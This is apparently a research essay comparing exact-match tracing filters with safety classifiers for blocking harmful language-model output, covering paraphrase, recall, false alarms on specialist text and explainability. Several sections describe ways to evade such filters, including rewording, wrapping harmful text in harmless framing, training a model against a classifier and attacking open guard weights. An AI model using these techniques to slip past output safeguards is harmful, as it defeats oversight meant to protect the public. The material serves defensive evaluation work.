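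Models vary widely in how much they copy. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 seemed to have memorised most of several books, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Qwen had memorised far less. A matching filter using the same corpus could therefore have quite different recall on two models. Copying of novels and encyclopedia articles is also a poor guide to copying of dangerous instructions, for which there is no comparable measurement.

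These studies make exact matching look more fragile than it needs to be, because they test for 50 identical tokens. Five edits split a 50-token passage into at most six pieces and leave at least 45 of the original tokens unchanged, so at least one piece has eight or more tokens. A filter that blocks any eight-token match would therefore catch every near-copy that Cooper and colleagues counted, as long as its corpus contained the original and its matches could run past full stops. OLMoTrace's matches cannot.

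A thorough paraphrase is another matter. Suppose a copied passage has 200 words and each word has the same independent chance of being different. The average number of unbroken runs would be:

| Share of words changed | Runs of at least 10 words | Runs of at least 50 words |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 7.0 | 0.08 |
| 30% | 1.6 | almost 0 |
| 50% | 0.09 | almost 0 |

The table is only a rough guide, because real paraphrases also change word order and tend to leave technical terms alone. It does show that the minimum match length has a large effect on what the filter catches. TraceShield's score can pass its threshold with three ordinary tokens, and if half the words change, about 12 runs of three or more words remain. Because such short matches can be enough, the filter may catch some fairly heavy rewording, but it may also block a lot of harmless text. Its rule against spans that occur more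 than three times in the index would discard many of these short matches.

Das and colleagues list rewording first among their method's limitations, noting that spans with the same meaning but different words "may go undetected". Yet when they explain why they chose exact search over embeddings, they say their index addresses paraphrases that slip past a model's safety training. An exact index can catch a paraphrase only if part of the original wording survives. They suggest adding semantic search, which has the drawbacks described earlier.

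### Classifiers and innocent paraphrase

Paraphrasing a response can also change a classifier's verdict, even though classifiers are meant to judge meaning. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six guard models from the Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families. A small language model generated responses to prompts about social groups, wrote several paraphrases of each, and discarded those it classified as having a different meaning. The researchers counted how often at least one remaining paraphrase scored on the opposite side of the 0.5 threshold from the original response.

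This happened less than 1% of the time when a guard model had classified the original as safe with high confidence. When it had classified the original as unsafe with high confidence, at least one paraphrase passed as safe in 36% to 75% of cases, depending on the guard. These errors matter most for a filter, because they let through rewordings of text it would have blocked.

The figures overstate how often a single innocent paraphrase would get past a guard. If a response has ten paraphrases and each has an independent 7% chance of changing the verdict, there is about a 52% chance that at least one will. The confidently unsafe group also seems to have been small for some guards, since one of the rates, 35.71%, is what 5 cases out of 14 would give.

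Some of the paraphrases probably also changed the meaning. On a standard set of sentence pairs, the model that checked them was correct on 64% of the pairs it accepted at the chosen level of similarity. It was correct more than 90% of the time only when the researchers kept just its most confident decisions. In one published example, a guard gave "Don't let anyone in" a 21% probability of being safe and "Prevent any unauthorized access" 90%. The second sentence allows people with permission to enter, so a different score may be reasonable.

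Even with these reservations, the results show that a classifier can fail to recognise the same content in new words, but not that it does worse than matching. A guard that misses 7% of paraphrases is still much better than an exact filter when the paraphrases no longer contain the text it looks for. Pinneri and Louizos tested short, mostly hateful statements, and long technical instructions might give a classifier more information.

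### Deliberate disguise

Someone who wants to get past an exact-match filter can ask the model to avoid standard phrasing. They don't need to know what is in the corpus, and the reworded instructions may be just as useful. To get past a classifier, they need text that still helps the reader but scores as harmless.

Disguising both a request and its answer can make the answer less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4, using a set of difficult science questions. The model answered 74% correctly without a disguise, 49% under one attack and 32% under the other. Weapons instructions obtained this way would presumably contain more mistakes too. However, the researchers expect that people could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

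An attacker can also train a model to evade a particular classifier. Wen and colleagues rewarded a Llama model for toxic answers without openly toxic words and penalised it when one classifier flagged them. That classifier's miss rate rose from 64% to 90%. The miss rate of the general language model, which was not used in the training, rose only from 58% to 63%. An attacker who can send a classifier many texts and see its scores may therefore be able to learn what kinds of text it misses, though this may be less useful against other classifiers.

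Gao tested a simpler disguise that left the harmful text unchanged and added harmless-looking sentences around it. The study compared the dedicated classifier with three small general models instructed to grade answers. Gao tested each system only on harmful answers it had already recognised, and tried four kinds of framing on each answer.

| Grader | Harmful answers recognised at first | Of these, missed under at least one framing |
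|---|---:|---:|
| Dedicated classifier | 97.4% | 3.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 100% |

If someone could try all four framings, the dedicated classifier would still catch about 94% of the harmful answers under every framing, Phi about 28% and the larger Qwen model about 3%. Two people checked 80 of the reframed answers that a grader had missed and, after settling their disagreements, judged all 80 to be still harmful. The framing had also misled one of the checkers in two cases.

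Gao studied models that researchers use to grade safety tests, so nothing was blocked. The dedicated classifier does nearly the same job as an output filter that scores the prompt and answer together, so its resistance to framing should largely carry over to such a filter. The results for general models are a reason for caution about simply prompting a chat model to act as a filter. They may not hold for larger models or better prompts, since Gao used models with at most 7 billion parameters and did not tune the instructions. The rates for the two Qwen models are also based on only 47 and 16 answers.

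The dedicated classifier did much worse when Gao used its weights to design the attack. That attack changed 21 of 30 verdicts that had been confident and correct. Companies such as Anthropic don't publish the weights of their classifiers, but anyone can download an open guard model and practise attacks on it.

Exact matching would withstand one disguise, framing, better than a general model would. Framing leaves the harmful passage unchanged word for word, so the filter would find it just as easily, provided the passage was in the corpus. This is an inference from how the search works, since Gao did not test a matching filter.

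*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* looked at a similar problem, in which a user surrounds harmful text with harmless text and asks a model to perform an ordinary task on it. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo still gave harmful responses over 30% of the time with the first Llama Guard and over 14% with the second. With OpenAI's moderation service, the rate stayed below 5.3% for every model in the study. A matching filter might recognise the harmful text in the request but miss it in the answer if the task involved rewording it.

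### Repairing a gap

Adding a missed text to the corpus lets a matching filter catch later copies, but it may still miss a paraphrase. The operator could have a language model write many variations and index those too, but there are too many possible variations to cover. Cooper and colleagues calculate that, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token text has more than a trillion variants that differ from it in at most two tokens. Most of these would be nonsense, and a search for short spans would catch the rest. Full paraphrases are harder to catch because they differ in far more than two tokens.

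Retraining a classifier can correct more than one miss at once. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on 105 harmful requests that a model had answered, and the guard caught 5. After training on other harmful requests in their original wording, it caught 41% of these requests, which were held out of training. Training on families of reworded requests raised this to 99%, but the guard also began flagging 38% of harmless requests with indirect wording. Adding families of harmless requests to the training data cut these false alarms to about 1% and left recall at about 90%.

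The same guard's average recall rose from 30% to 44% on 24 other collections of harmful requests, so the fix also helped outside its own test, but much less completely. The study tested requests, and its exact rates may not apply to completions, which give a classifier more text to use. Wen and colleagues also report that retraining toxicity classifiers on their veiled answers helped the classifiers detect more of them.

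Pinneri and Louizos trained their guard models to give all paraphrases of a response about the same safety score, without new human labels. Training towards the average score made the guards consistent partly by making them call more text safe, so the researchers chose a lower target when a few paraphrases scored much safer than the rest. Across the six guards, this cut the average rate of changed verdicts by 45% to 81%, and accuracy on a separate safety test improved for five of them.

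The training also helped with unfamiliar styles, such as legal language and pirate talk, but not in every case. Verdict changes became rarer in all six models for responses confidently classified as unsafe, but more common in three of them for responses confidently classified as safe. Retraining can thus fix many related misses at once, but the operator has to test the classifier again to find out what else has changed. The effect of adding an entry to a corpus is much easier to predict.

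### Testing both filters on the same completions

A paired experiment would settle most of this question. Researchers would collect completions from several models and keep those that people judged harmful, whether or not they could be traced to a source. They would test each one in its original form, in a neutral technical tone, and as a paraphrase. Experts would check that every version was still dangerous, since failing to block a paraphrase that spoils the instructions should not count as a miss.

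*HarmMetric Eval* (2025) offers a partial template for such a dataset. It gives each harmful prompt a reference answer, four harmful responses and a range of harmless ones, including some that redirect the user to an ethical alternative and some that agree to help but contain no useful information. The experiment would also need harmless technical text on the same subjects as the prompts. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) recommends a similar control for studies of copying, because models can reproduce text they never saw in training. In this experiment, the control would show how often ordinary writing about chemistry or computer security matches the unsafe corpus by chance.

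The researchers would then run both filters on every text. They would use some of the harmless texts to set each filter's threshold so that both had the same false positive rate, perhaps 1%. Otherwise, a filter could appear to handle paraphrases better merely because it blocked more of everything. They would then check the rate on the remaining harmless texts. If there were 10,000 of these, a true rate of 1% would produce about 100 false alarms, give or take 20.

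The test should run matching twice, once with a corpus that contains the known sources of the completions and once with a corpus that leaves them out. The first run would show how well matching copes with new wording when someone has already found the dangerous document, and the second would show how well it copes when nobody has. The classifier's training data should also exclude the test completions and their paraphrases.

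Because both filters would run on the same completions, the researchers could count the cases where only one was right. Suppose that among 500 paraphrases, the classifier caught 60 that matching missed, and matching caught 20 that the classifier missed. The classifier's recall would then be 8 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 11 points. Using matching alongside the classifier could catch those 20 as well. If the researchers repeated the count for the original and neutral versions, they could see whether the 20 were mostly light edits of known documents, which a shorter minimum span might also catch.

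## Which blocks more harmless technical text

Harmful completions are rare in ordinary use, so a filter can have a low false positive rate and still be wrong nearly every time it blocks something. If a chatbot writes a million completions and 100 are harmful, a filter with 95% recall and a 0.38% false positive rate would block 95 harmful completions and about 3,800 harmless ones, so about 2.4% of its blocks would be correct. A filter with 65% recall and a 2.1% false positive rate would block 65 harmful completions and about 21,000 harmless ones, so about 0.3% of its blocks would be correct.

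These rates are similar to the published results for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and for TraceShield, but they don't show that classifiers are better. Anthropic's 95% comes from jailbreaks about chemical weapons, and its 0.38% is a rise in refusals on real traffic, though some of those refusals may have been correct. Das and colleagues tested TraceShield on disguised requests about five kinds of harm and on a separate set of safe prompts. The rates could have been quite different if each filter had been tested on the other's data.

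The effect of rarity is easiest to see as a ratio:

correct blocks / wrong blocks = (recall / false positive rate) × (harmful completions / harmless completions)

About 1 in 10,000 completions here is unsafe. Per million completions, raising recall from 95% to 100% would add five correct blocks, while cutting the false positive rate by 90% would prevent about 3,400 wrong ones. A filter with 95% recall could block only about one in 10,500 harmless completions if half of its blocks are to be correct.

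Safety benchmarks can hide this because they contain far more harmful text than real traffic does. In the test by da Cruz Filho and colleagues, 5,761 prompts were harmful and 600 were harmless. Precision measured on a test that is 90% harmful is a very poor guide to precision in ordinary use. The version of Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion parameters had a precision of 99.3%, and the researchers remark that almost nothing it blocked was harmless. It flagged 29 of the 600 harmless prompts, or 4.8%, and caught 73.6% of the harmful ones. At the same rates, it would block about 74 harmful and 48,000 harmless completions out of the million, for a precision of 0.15%. Its real precision would probably be higher, since the researchers favoured harmless prompts that look harmful.

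An average over all traffic can also hide a high false positive rate for specialists. Suppose 1% of harmless completions are about subjects such as toxicology or computer security, and a filter blocks 30% of these but only 0.05% of other harmless completions. Its overall false positive rate is about 0.35%, but a toxicologist would lose nearly a third of the harmless answers in their field.

### Harmless sentences in unsafe documents

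As the bleach warning showed, a matching filter can block a harmless sentence that also appears in a dangerous document. Technical documents contain many such sentences. A guide to making explosives may define oxidation or tell the reader to wear goggles, and a malware tutorial may include ten lines of file-opening code copied from a programming manual.

Das and colleagues reviewed false alarms by hand and described three kinds. Some completions contained words similar to an unsafe pattern but were harmless in context. Others used a word with two meanings, such as "fuse", which can be part of an electrical circuit or of a bomb. In the remaining cases, the reviewers found no source for the passage that the search had supposedly traced. The paper gives no counts for these kinds, and it pools TraceShield's errors with those of Prov-Decode, the defence that steers a model away from risky wording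 as it generates text.

The last kind of error is odd because an exact search can return only passages in its index, so it shouldn't produce a source that doesn't exist. This is another sign that the tests used approximate matching at least some of the time. The "fuse" errors can't have come from that word alone, because a single word would have to be extremely rare to pass TraceShield's threshold. They presumably involved a short phrase that an electrician and a bomb-maker might both use.

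TraceShield's rule against common spans should prevent some false alarms on stock phrases such as "wear gloves and eye protection", and Das and colleagues report that it made tracing 18% more precise. But the rule does little to prevent false alarms on harmless technical phrases that are uncommon, which specialists tend to write.

Some of the phrases that Das and colleagues themselves treat as dangerous could appear in professional work:

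| Matched phrase | Published score (threshold 20) | Who might write it innocently |
|---|---:|---|
| "Fentanyl (2mg) and digoxin" | 42.5 | A toxicologist describing overdoses |
| "Cloned the RFID badge using a proxmark device" | 48.6 | A security consultant testing a client's doors |
| "Ammonium nitrate prills and fuel" | 57.5 | A mining engineer describing a common blasting agent |

The score is the same whoever writes the phrase and for whatever purpose.

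TraceShield's published false positive rate of 2.1% is the share of "safe prompts" it refused. Das and colleagues don't say how many prompts there were or what they were about, so the figure doesn't tell us how often TraceShield blocks harmless technical text. They set the threshold using conversations from a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness and questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, but they don't say whether the 2.1% comes from the same material. If most of the safe prompts were everyday questions, the rate for chemistry or security could be much higher.

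The stated margin of error doesn't help either. Das and colleagues report that all their results have a relative margin of at most 1.3%. Achieving that for a false positive rate of 2.1% would take about a million safe prompts. They probably mean 1.3 percentage points, which is the margin 5,200 prompts would give for a rate near 42%, the share of unsafe completions without a defence. If the same margin applied to the false positive rate, the true rate could be between 0.8% and 3.4%.

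Some blocks that the benchmark counts as correct may also be false alarms. Its prompts include questions about the symptoms of taking too much vitamin A, the ingredients of early fireworks, and how a chemistry teacher can safely demonstrate reactions that give off heat, all of which could have harmless answers. The researchers kept prompts even when the models had merely failed to refuse, so a filter could get credit for blocking a harmless answer. The false positive rate would not include these errors because the researchers calculated it on other prompts.

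### Copying filters that block licences

Companies already run output filters against copying, and these seem to have a similar weakness with a different collection of text. Claude users sometimes get an error when a filter blocks its output. According to Anthropic's *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?*, the error generally results from efforts to stop Claude from reproducing existing material, rather than from a judgement that the content is improper. Anthropic acknowledges that the block also affects people who aren't trying to copy anything.

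In *Tell HN*, a post on the forum Hacker News, one such person, the programmer freedomben, described asking Claude to add the AGPLv3, a standard open-source licence, to three separate projects. The error appeared each time. Freedomben reproduced it four times in all and linked to earlier complaints by others. Gemini users have similarly complained that Google's service stopped answers as possible copying when they were working with their own documents.

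These are users' accounts, and they don't show how often such errors happen. Neither company has published its exact method, so a classifier could also be involved. But a licence is the kind of text that a matching filter would wrongly block, even if it detected the copying perfectly, because programmers are supposed to copy the licence word for word. Its publisher allows anyone to distribute copies but not to change the wording.

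A rule like TraceShield's would probably let the licence through because many projects contain it. The same rule would work poorly in a copyright filter, since popular song lyrics also appear on many websites. The operator could instead keep a list of texts that anyone may copy, but somebody would have to think of each one.

Matching is more likely to block the same harmless text repeatedly than its average error rate suggests. If an entry in the collection wrongly matches a licence, everyone who asks for that licence may be blocked, however many times they try. A user could ask the model to reword most technical explanations, but there is much less room to reword a licence, a legally required safety warning or a line of code that has to be exact.

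### What guard models flag

A classifier that relies on vocabulary can wrongly flag a security engineer's notes even if they contain no copied unsafe text, because they share many words with harmful examples about hacking.

A classifier that relies almost entirely on wording can flag many harmless prompts. Alongside their language models, Da Cruz Filho and colleagues trained a simple classifier that gives weights to words, pairs of words and short runs of letters. It sorted harmful prompts into categories better than any of the other small classifiers on the main test. But it flagged 25.2% of the 600 harmless prompts, compared with 4.8% for the larger Llama Guard 3. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 flagged 11.5%, and a small language model trained on the larger version's labels flagged 3.8%.

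Vocabulary therefore shows fairly well which kind of harm a text is about, but it is a poor way to tell harmful from harmless text on the same subject. This is also a reason to worry about matching filters that count very short spans as matches, although the simple classifier is not a matching filter, and nobody tested a matching filter on these prompts.

Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, give a more detailed account of false alarms, including some on model replies. Their guard model has 0.6 billion parameters and checks text in Russian and English. They tried to avoid the vocabulary problem by pairing harmful training examples with harmless ones on the same subject where they could. One of their test sets has similar pairs, such as drugs and pharmacology. For each of these subjects, it contains 110 harmless replies and 110 harmful ones:

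| Subject of the replies | Harmless replies flagged | Harmful replies missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cybercrime | 37.3% | 0% |
| Non-violent crime | 37.3% | 0% |
| Weapons | 29.1% | 0% |
| Copyright infringement | 18.2% | 1.8% |
| Drugs | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Self-harm | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Violence | 0% | 0% |

The model distinguished pharmacology from drug crime quite well, so sensitive vocabulary doesn't always cause false alarms. It did much worse on cybercrime, even though that category had the most labelled harmful training examples (about 7,600).

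The written policy is unlikely to be the main reason for these false alarms. The model's built-in instructions define neutral educational, medical and defensive text as safe unless it helps someone do harm. Anthropic could reduce its biology false alarms by narrowing a very broad policy, but Oblakov and colleagues would need a better model or a different threshold. A higher threshold might help with cybercrime and weapons, where the model missed no harmful replies and so could lose some recall.

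### One model, three false positive rates

The same guard model had very different false positive rates on three sets of replies:

| Set of replies | Harmless replies | Share flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Russian replies used during development | 884 | 4.3% |
| English replies from the public Aegis-2.0 dataset | 419 | 19.3% |
| Russian replies kept back until the model was finished | 71 | 56.3% |

The last figure comes from only 71 replies, but its 95% confidence interval is 44.8% to 67.3%, well above the rates on the other two sets. Oblakov and colleagues think the style of the text may explain the high rate. The replies continue role-play scenes that users had set up as jailbreaks, and they count as safe when they contain nothing harmful. The model flagged 18 of the 31 replies that went along with the scene harmlessly and 22 of the 40 in which the assistant refused. Blocking a refusal does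 the user little harm, so the overall rate overstates the practical damage, but it would still be 58% without the refusals.

The researchers gave the model each reply without the request that led to it. A request can show that the purpose is innocent, so a filter that reads both might do better. The researchers also formatted the replies as user messages. Formatting them as replies instead made little difference to overall accuracy on the English set, but the researchers did not repeat this check on the set with the 56.3% rate.

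The software running the model also changed the results. With the same model and the same Russian development replies, one setup produced 23 false alarms (a false positive rate of 2.6%) and another produced 38 (4.3%). An operator who relied on one published rate could therefore be somewhat wrong even about the same audience, and badly wrong about a new one.

Comparing guard models on the same replies shows why the false positive rate also needs to appear next to the miss rate. These are results for the Russian development replies, 61 of which were harmful:

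| Guard model | Harmless replies flagged | Harmful replies missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 3% | 16% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8 billion parameters | under 1% | 26% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason, 8 billion parameters | under 1% | 43% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 1% | 66% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion parameters | 5% | 69% |

Llama Guard 3 raised few false alarms here partly because it flagged so little. It missed about four times as many harmful replies as HiveTraceGuard-Pro, so the middle column alone could mislead someone choosing between them. Oblakov and colleagues wrote this test and used it while developing HiveTraceGuard-Pro, which gave their model an advantage.

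### Disguised text that is harmless

Training a classifier to recognize disguised harmful requests can make it more likely to flag harmless text written in an unusual way. Oblakov and colleagues altered both harmful and harmless Russian requests, for example by adding symbols, mixing upper and lower case, or spelling Russian words in Latin letters. The model flagged 5.3% of the harmless requests in their original form and 13.9% across the altered versions.

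Some changes to the requests caused many more errors than others. The model flagged 26.2% of harmless requests that looked as if the user had typed with the wrong keyboard layout, a common accident for people who switch between Russian and English. It flagged 17.3% of harmless requests in capital letters. When the researchers rewrote requests informally, the model's main error was missing harmful ones, which it did 30.7% of the time.

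The researchers added training data six times and changed the training objective once, but none of these changes removed the trade-off between recall on disguised harmful requests and false alarms on disguised harmless ones. Improving one repeatedly made the other worse.

The added false alarms may not be inevitable. In the Llama Guard 3 experiment described earlier, training on reworded harmless requests removed nearly all of them and reduced recall modestly. Oblakov and colleagues also trained on harmless disguised text, but their model is much smaller, and they note that their tests can't show whether the data or the model's size limited its performance. Their disguises also scrambled letters rather than rewording sentences.

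These results matter more for checking requests than for checking completions, because a chatbot rarely writes in the wrong keyboard layout unless someone asks it to. But technical answers contain odd strings, such as chemical formulas, shell commands and encoded data, and a classifier trained to treat strange characters as a sign of disguised text might flag them. Oblakov and colleagues did not test this. A matching filter would flag an odd string only if the same string was in its corpus.

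### Benchmarks for over-refusal

XSTest and OR-Bench are collections of prompts built to measure over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests. XSTest contains safe questions with alarming words, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. OR-Bench includes a subset chosen for its difficulty, and Anthropic used OR-Bench when setting the thresholds of its Constitutional Classifiers.

Oblakov and colleagues tested 35 openly available guard models on XSTest and OR-Bench. HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 35.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with a median of 10.0% for all 35 models. On the difficult part of OR-Bench, it flagged 60.7%, compared with a median of 58.3%. The medians are only a rough guide because some of the 35 models detect only prompt injection (attempts to override a system's instructions) and can flag almost everything or almost nothing.

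Guard models differ a great deal on these tests. The larger YuFeng model scored 0.870 on OR-Bench, averaged over two sets of prompts. Given how that score is calculated, the model flagged at most 23% of the difficult harmless prompts. It also had the highest overall score of the 35 models. A model can therefore catch harm without flagging a large share of difficult harmless prompts, although this one missed many of the harmful Russian replies.

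Some apparent false alarms are not classifier errors. On one set of Russian replies from a collection called RTP-LX, the median guard model flagged 90.5% of the replies labelled harmless. When so many models trained by different companies flag these replies, the labels are worth rechecking. They may reflect a narrower definition of harm than the one the models learned.

XSTest and OR-Bench are also poor substitutes for a test on technical completions. Their prompts are usually a sentence or two long, while a completion may run to several paragraphs of chemistry, with many more chances to trigger a filter. The prompts were also chosen because they were likely to be misclassified, so a rate of 58% on OR-Bench doesn't mean that a guard would block 58% of a chemist's answers. Neither benchmark includes the corpus of unsafe text that a matching filter would need.

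Anthropic's figure of 0.05% of real requests refused is much closer to everyday use, but it mostly covers requests unrelated to chemical weapons or similar subjects. Neither kind of figure gives the rate for ordinary professional work on sensitive subjects, nor does TraceShield's 2.1%, so the published evidence doesn't show which method blocks more of that work.

### Who loses text to a filter

False alarms can also affect some groups more than others. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) compared filters that developers use to remove harmful text before training a model. They identified the people named in five samples of web pages, each with about 103,000 documents, and used public records to sort these people by gender and origin. The "post-colonial" group includes people from formerly colonised countries and from certain ethnic minorities in Western countries,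 such as African Americans.

The researchers ran two word lists and three toxicity classifiers on every sentence that named one of these people. The percentages are the share of mentions that each filter removed:

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shutterstock's list of obscene words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase list of hateful terms | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
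| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |

With every filter, a group of women lost the largest share of its mentions. The difference was tiny for Perspective but large for the other two classifiers. Profanity-check removed mentions of Western women about four times as often as mentions of Western men. The ratio for the Shutterstock word list was less than two, but the list removed many more mentions overall. The word list had the largest gap in percentage points and a classifier had the largest ratio, so these results don't favour either approach.

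Not all of these removals were mistakes. Among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, and a developer might want to exclude much of that text. Stranisci and Hardmeier did not have people check whether each sentence was harmful, so they could compare how often the filters removed mentions of each group, but not how often those removals were mistakes. Either way, women make up a smaller share of the people mentioned in the remaining training data.

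Some of the matched terms point to real errors. "Married to" was among the five most common matches for the Hatebase list, but the phrase appears in thousands of ordinary biographies and seems unlikely to identify hate speech. "Sex" was among the most common matches for the Shutterstock list, but it is also a standard column heading in medical research, so a filter using that list could remove a table of patients by age and sex.

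The classifiers often disagreed about which sentences were harmful. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText flagged, so switching classifiers could change who is affected by errors even if the overall error rate stayed the same.

These filters are cruder than those used on chatbots, and they remove training text rather than answers. The study is still a good reason to break down false positive rates by the people a text is about, as well as by its subject. The published results for TraceShield and Anthropic's classifiers don't do this.

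### Both filters on the same technical text

The experiment proposed earlier for reworded text could also show which method blocks more harmless technical text, if it included answers to questions from ordinary professional work. Researchers could collect these questions from chemists, nurses and security engineers, have several models answer them, and have other specialists in each field label the answers as harmless or not. The labellers should not know what either filter decided, and they would need a shared definition of harmless, such as giving someone who wants to do damage no meaningful help beyond what a standard textbook offers.

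The completions should include harmless text that is difficult for each method. Matching has difficulty with safety warnings, licences, standard code and passages that harmless sources share with documents in the unsafe corpus. The classifier has difficulty with frank discussion of poisons, infections and software flaws in wording that appears in no unsafe document. A test that included text difficult for only one method would favour the other.

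Researchers should set both filters to catch the same share of harmful completions, perhaps 80%, and then compare how much harmless technical text each one blocks. If the matching filter can't reach 80% at any setting, they could lower the target for both filters and report the highest share that matching caught.

The test would have to be large. If a filter blocked none of 6,000 harmless completions, its true false positive rate would probably be below 0.05%. If the completions were split evenly among three fields, blocking none of the 2,000 in one field would only show that the rate there was probably below 0.15%. The researchers could again count the completions on which only one filter was wrong. Suppose that, among the 6,000, matching blocked 60 that the classifier passed, and the classifier blocked 30 that matching passed. Matching's false positive rate would then be half a percentage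 point higher, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.8 points.

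## Which can give reasons that others can check

Error rates can tell a toxicologist how often a filter blocks harmless answers in their field, but not why it blocked a particular one. Das and colleagues regard the ability to explain single blocks as a major advantage of matching. Whether they are right depends on what the explanation is for, because people use the word for four different things:

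- A reason shown to the user helps that person decide whether to reword the request, look elsewhere or complain.
- A log helps the developer reproduce the block and fix its cause.
- Evidence for an outside auditor makes it possible to check the block without taking the company's word for it.
- A ground for appeal is a claim that the user can dispute and a reviewer can reject, such as "this answer gives working instructions for making poison gas".

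One record rarely serves all four purposes. A developer may need to know which bomb manual an answer matched, but the company shouldn't name it to the person who asked for bomb instructions. A bare notice that a filter blocked the output, like the one freedomben got from Claude, informs the user but contains no claim they can dispute.

### Gemini's codes for copying and harm

Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* lists the data that Gemini can return to programmers with an answer, including a code for why the model stopped. The code RECITATION means the text may repeat a source, and SAFETY means it may violate a safety policy. RECITATION is about copying rather than danger, so it only illustrates how a matching filter for unsafe text could report its reasons.

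| | RECITATION | SAFETY |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the stop | Possible repetition of a source | Possible violation of a safety policy |
| Data that can explain it | The source's web address, title, licence and publication date, and where the passage starts and ends in the answer | The category of harm, its probability and severity, and whether that rating caused the block |
| No field for | The matching passage as it appears in the source | The words that raised the score, or the rule they broke |

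Developers don't always get all of this information. The documentation does not guarantee a citation with every RECITATION stop. If a safety block occurs during streaming, the developer gets scores for text they can't read. If a RECITATION stop also removed the text, the citation's start and end positions would be useless. Other codes are even vaguer. PROHIBITED_CONTENT means only that the content "may be prohibited", and OTHER covers any reason not on the list, although a separate message field can add detail.

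*No response due to RECITATION finishReason*, a thread on Google's developer forum, describes a programmer using Gemini 1.5 Pro to tidy up code that users had supplied. The service stopped with a RECITATION code and a link to another page, although all the safety ratings were negligible. The programmer could check the match by comparing the code with the linked page, which a safety score doesn't allow. But the link didn't show whether the copying was a problem, since the user had provided the code.

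Another developer in the thread got the same code when transcribing noisy audio and blamed long runs of "na na na". A third found that resending the same prompt sometimes worked. These reports concern an old model, and none of the developers could see how the filter produced its result. Neither set of data fields includes a way to appeal.

### What a match proves

TraceShield can provide the matched span, its score and a pointer to its location in the source document. The span and pointer are good evidence only that these words occur in that document. Anyone with the document can check this, and two honest people should get the same result. The score adds little, since it measures length and rarity.

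A match is much weaker evidence that the document caused the answer. Das and colleagues write that their system identifies the span that "most likely caused" a completion, but they also say they have not verified the causal link. The unsafe corpus is only a small part of what a model learns from. In the bleach example, the model may have learned the warning from the safety leaflet, but the filter would return the forum post because only the post is in its index.

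When a span of the answer occurs more than ten times in the training data, OLMoTrace retrieves ten of those occurrences at random, so two people checking the same answer may see different sources. Liu and colleagues caution against treating any of these sources as a cause of the answer.

The matched words may also have little to do with the part of an answer that matters. *One Model, Many Morals* (2026) used OLMoTrace to examine a model's answers to moral questions. About 86% of the copied tokens were in the model's preliminary reasoning, 12% were in its explanation and about 1% were in its decision. The decision was presumably much shorter, which would explain some of the difference. Still, a developer who saw only that the answer contained copied text could easily misjudge where the decision came from.

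An operator can forbid text that appears in a weapons manual without proving that the model learned it there. But the block is then justified only if the words are dangerous, and a match can't prove that either. In one example from Das and colleagues, TraceShield blocks an answer about self-harm because a span matches a post on a medical forum. Someone may have added the post to the corpus because it encouraged self-harm, or it may have come in with the rest of the website.

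An auditor would therefore need to know who judged the document harmful, when, and under which rule. The pointer that Das and colleagues describe includes none of this. If reviewers also marked the harmful passage when they added a document, the auditor could see whether the filter had matched that passage or a harmless sentence elsewhere.

### Finding the true source among look-alikes

It is hard to test whether a program has found the true source of an answer, because usually nobody knows the true source. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, avoided this problem by inventing the sources. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about people, places and events that don't exist, trained nine open models further on the articles, and then asked those nine questions about them.

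For each article, the researchers also made look-alikes that kept the topic and much of the wording but removed or changed the facts needed to answer the questions. A tracing method succeeded if its first ten results included the article or a version that preserved those facts. The table gives the average success rates for the nine models:

| How the researchers asked | Best standard search | Trained scorer |
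|---|---:|---:|
| Plain question | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Many words replaced with unrelated ones | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Question inside a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Question surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Indirect question | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| **Average** | **37.3%** | **52.2%** |

The first column overstates how well ordinary search works, because Li and colleagues tried eleven search methods and counted the best one for each model and type of question. An auditor couldn't know in advance which method that would be. The trained scorer did better, but it missed the source nearly half the time even with ten attempts. It also returns a whole document, so a person still has to find the relevant sentence.

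A method based on word overlap found the source at most 0.1% of the time on the two models with detailed results, no better than picking ten documents at random. This result doesn't rule out exact matching for longer text, because the answers were short phrases and the method compared each one with an entire document. A suffix-array search would easily find a long copied sentence but would have little to match in a two-word answer.

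Exact search can also fail to identify the true source when copied text has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* found that OLMoTrace did well on seven-token pieces of code with renamed variables. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the right source near the top was about 30 to 45 percentage points lower than that of the study's own method, because many other files shared the short matches that remained.

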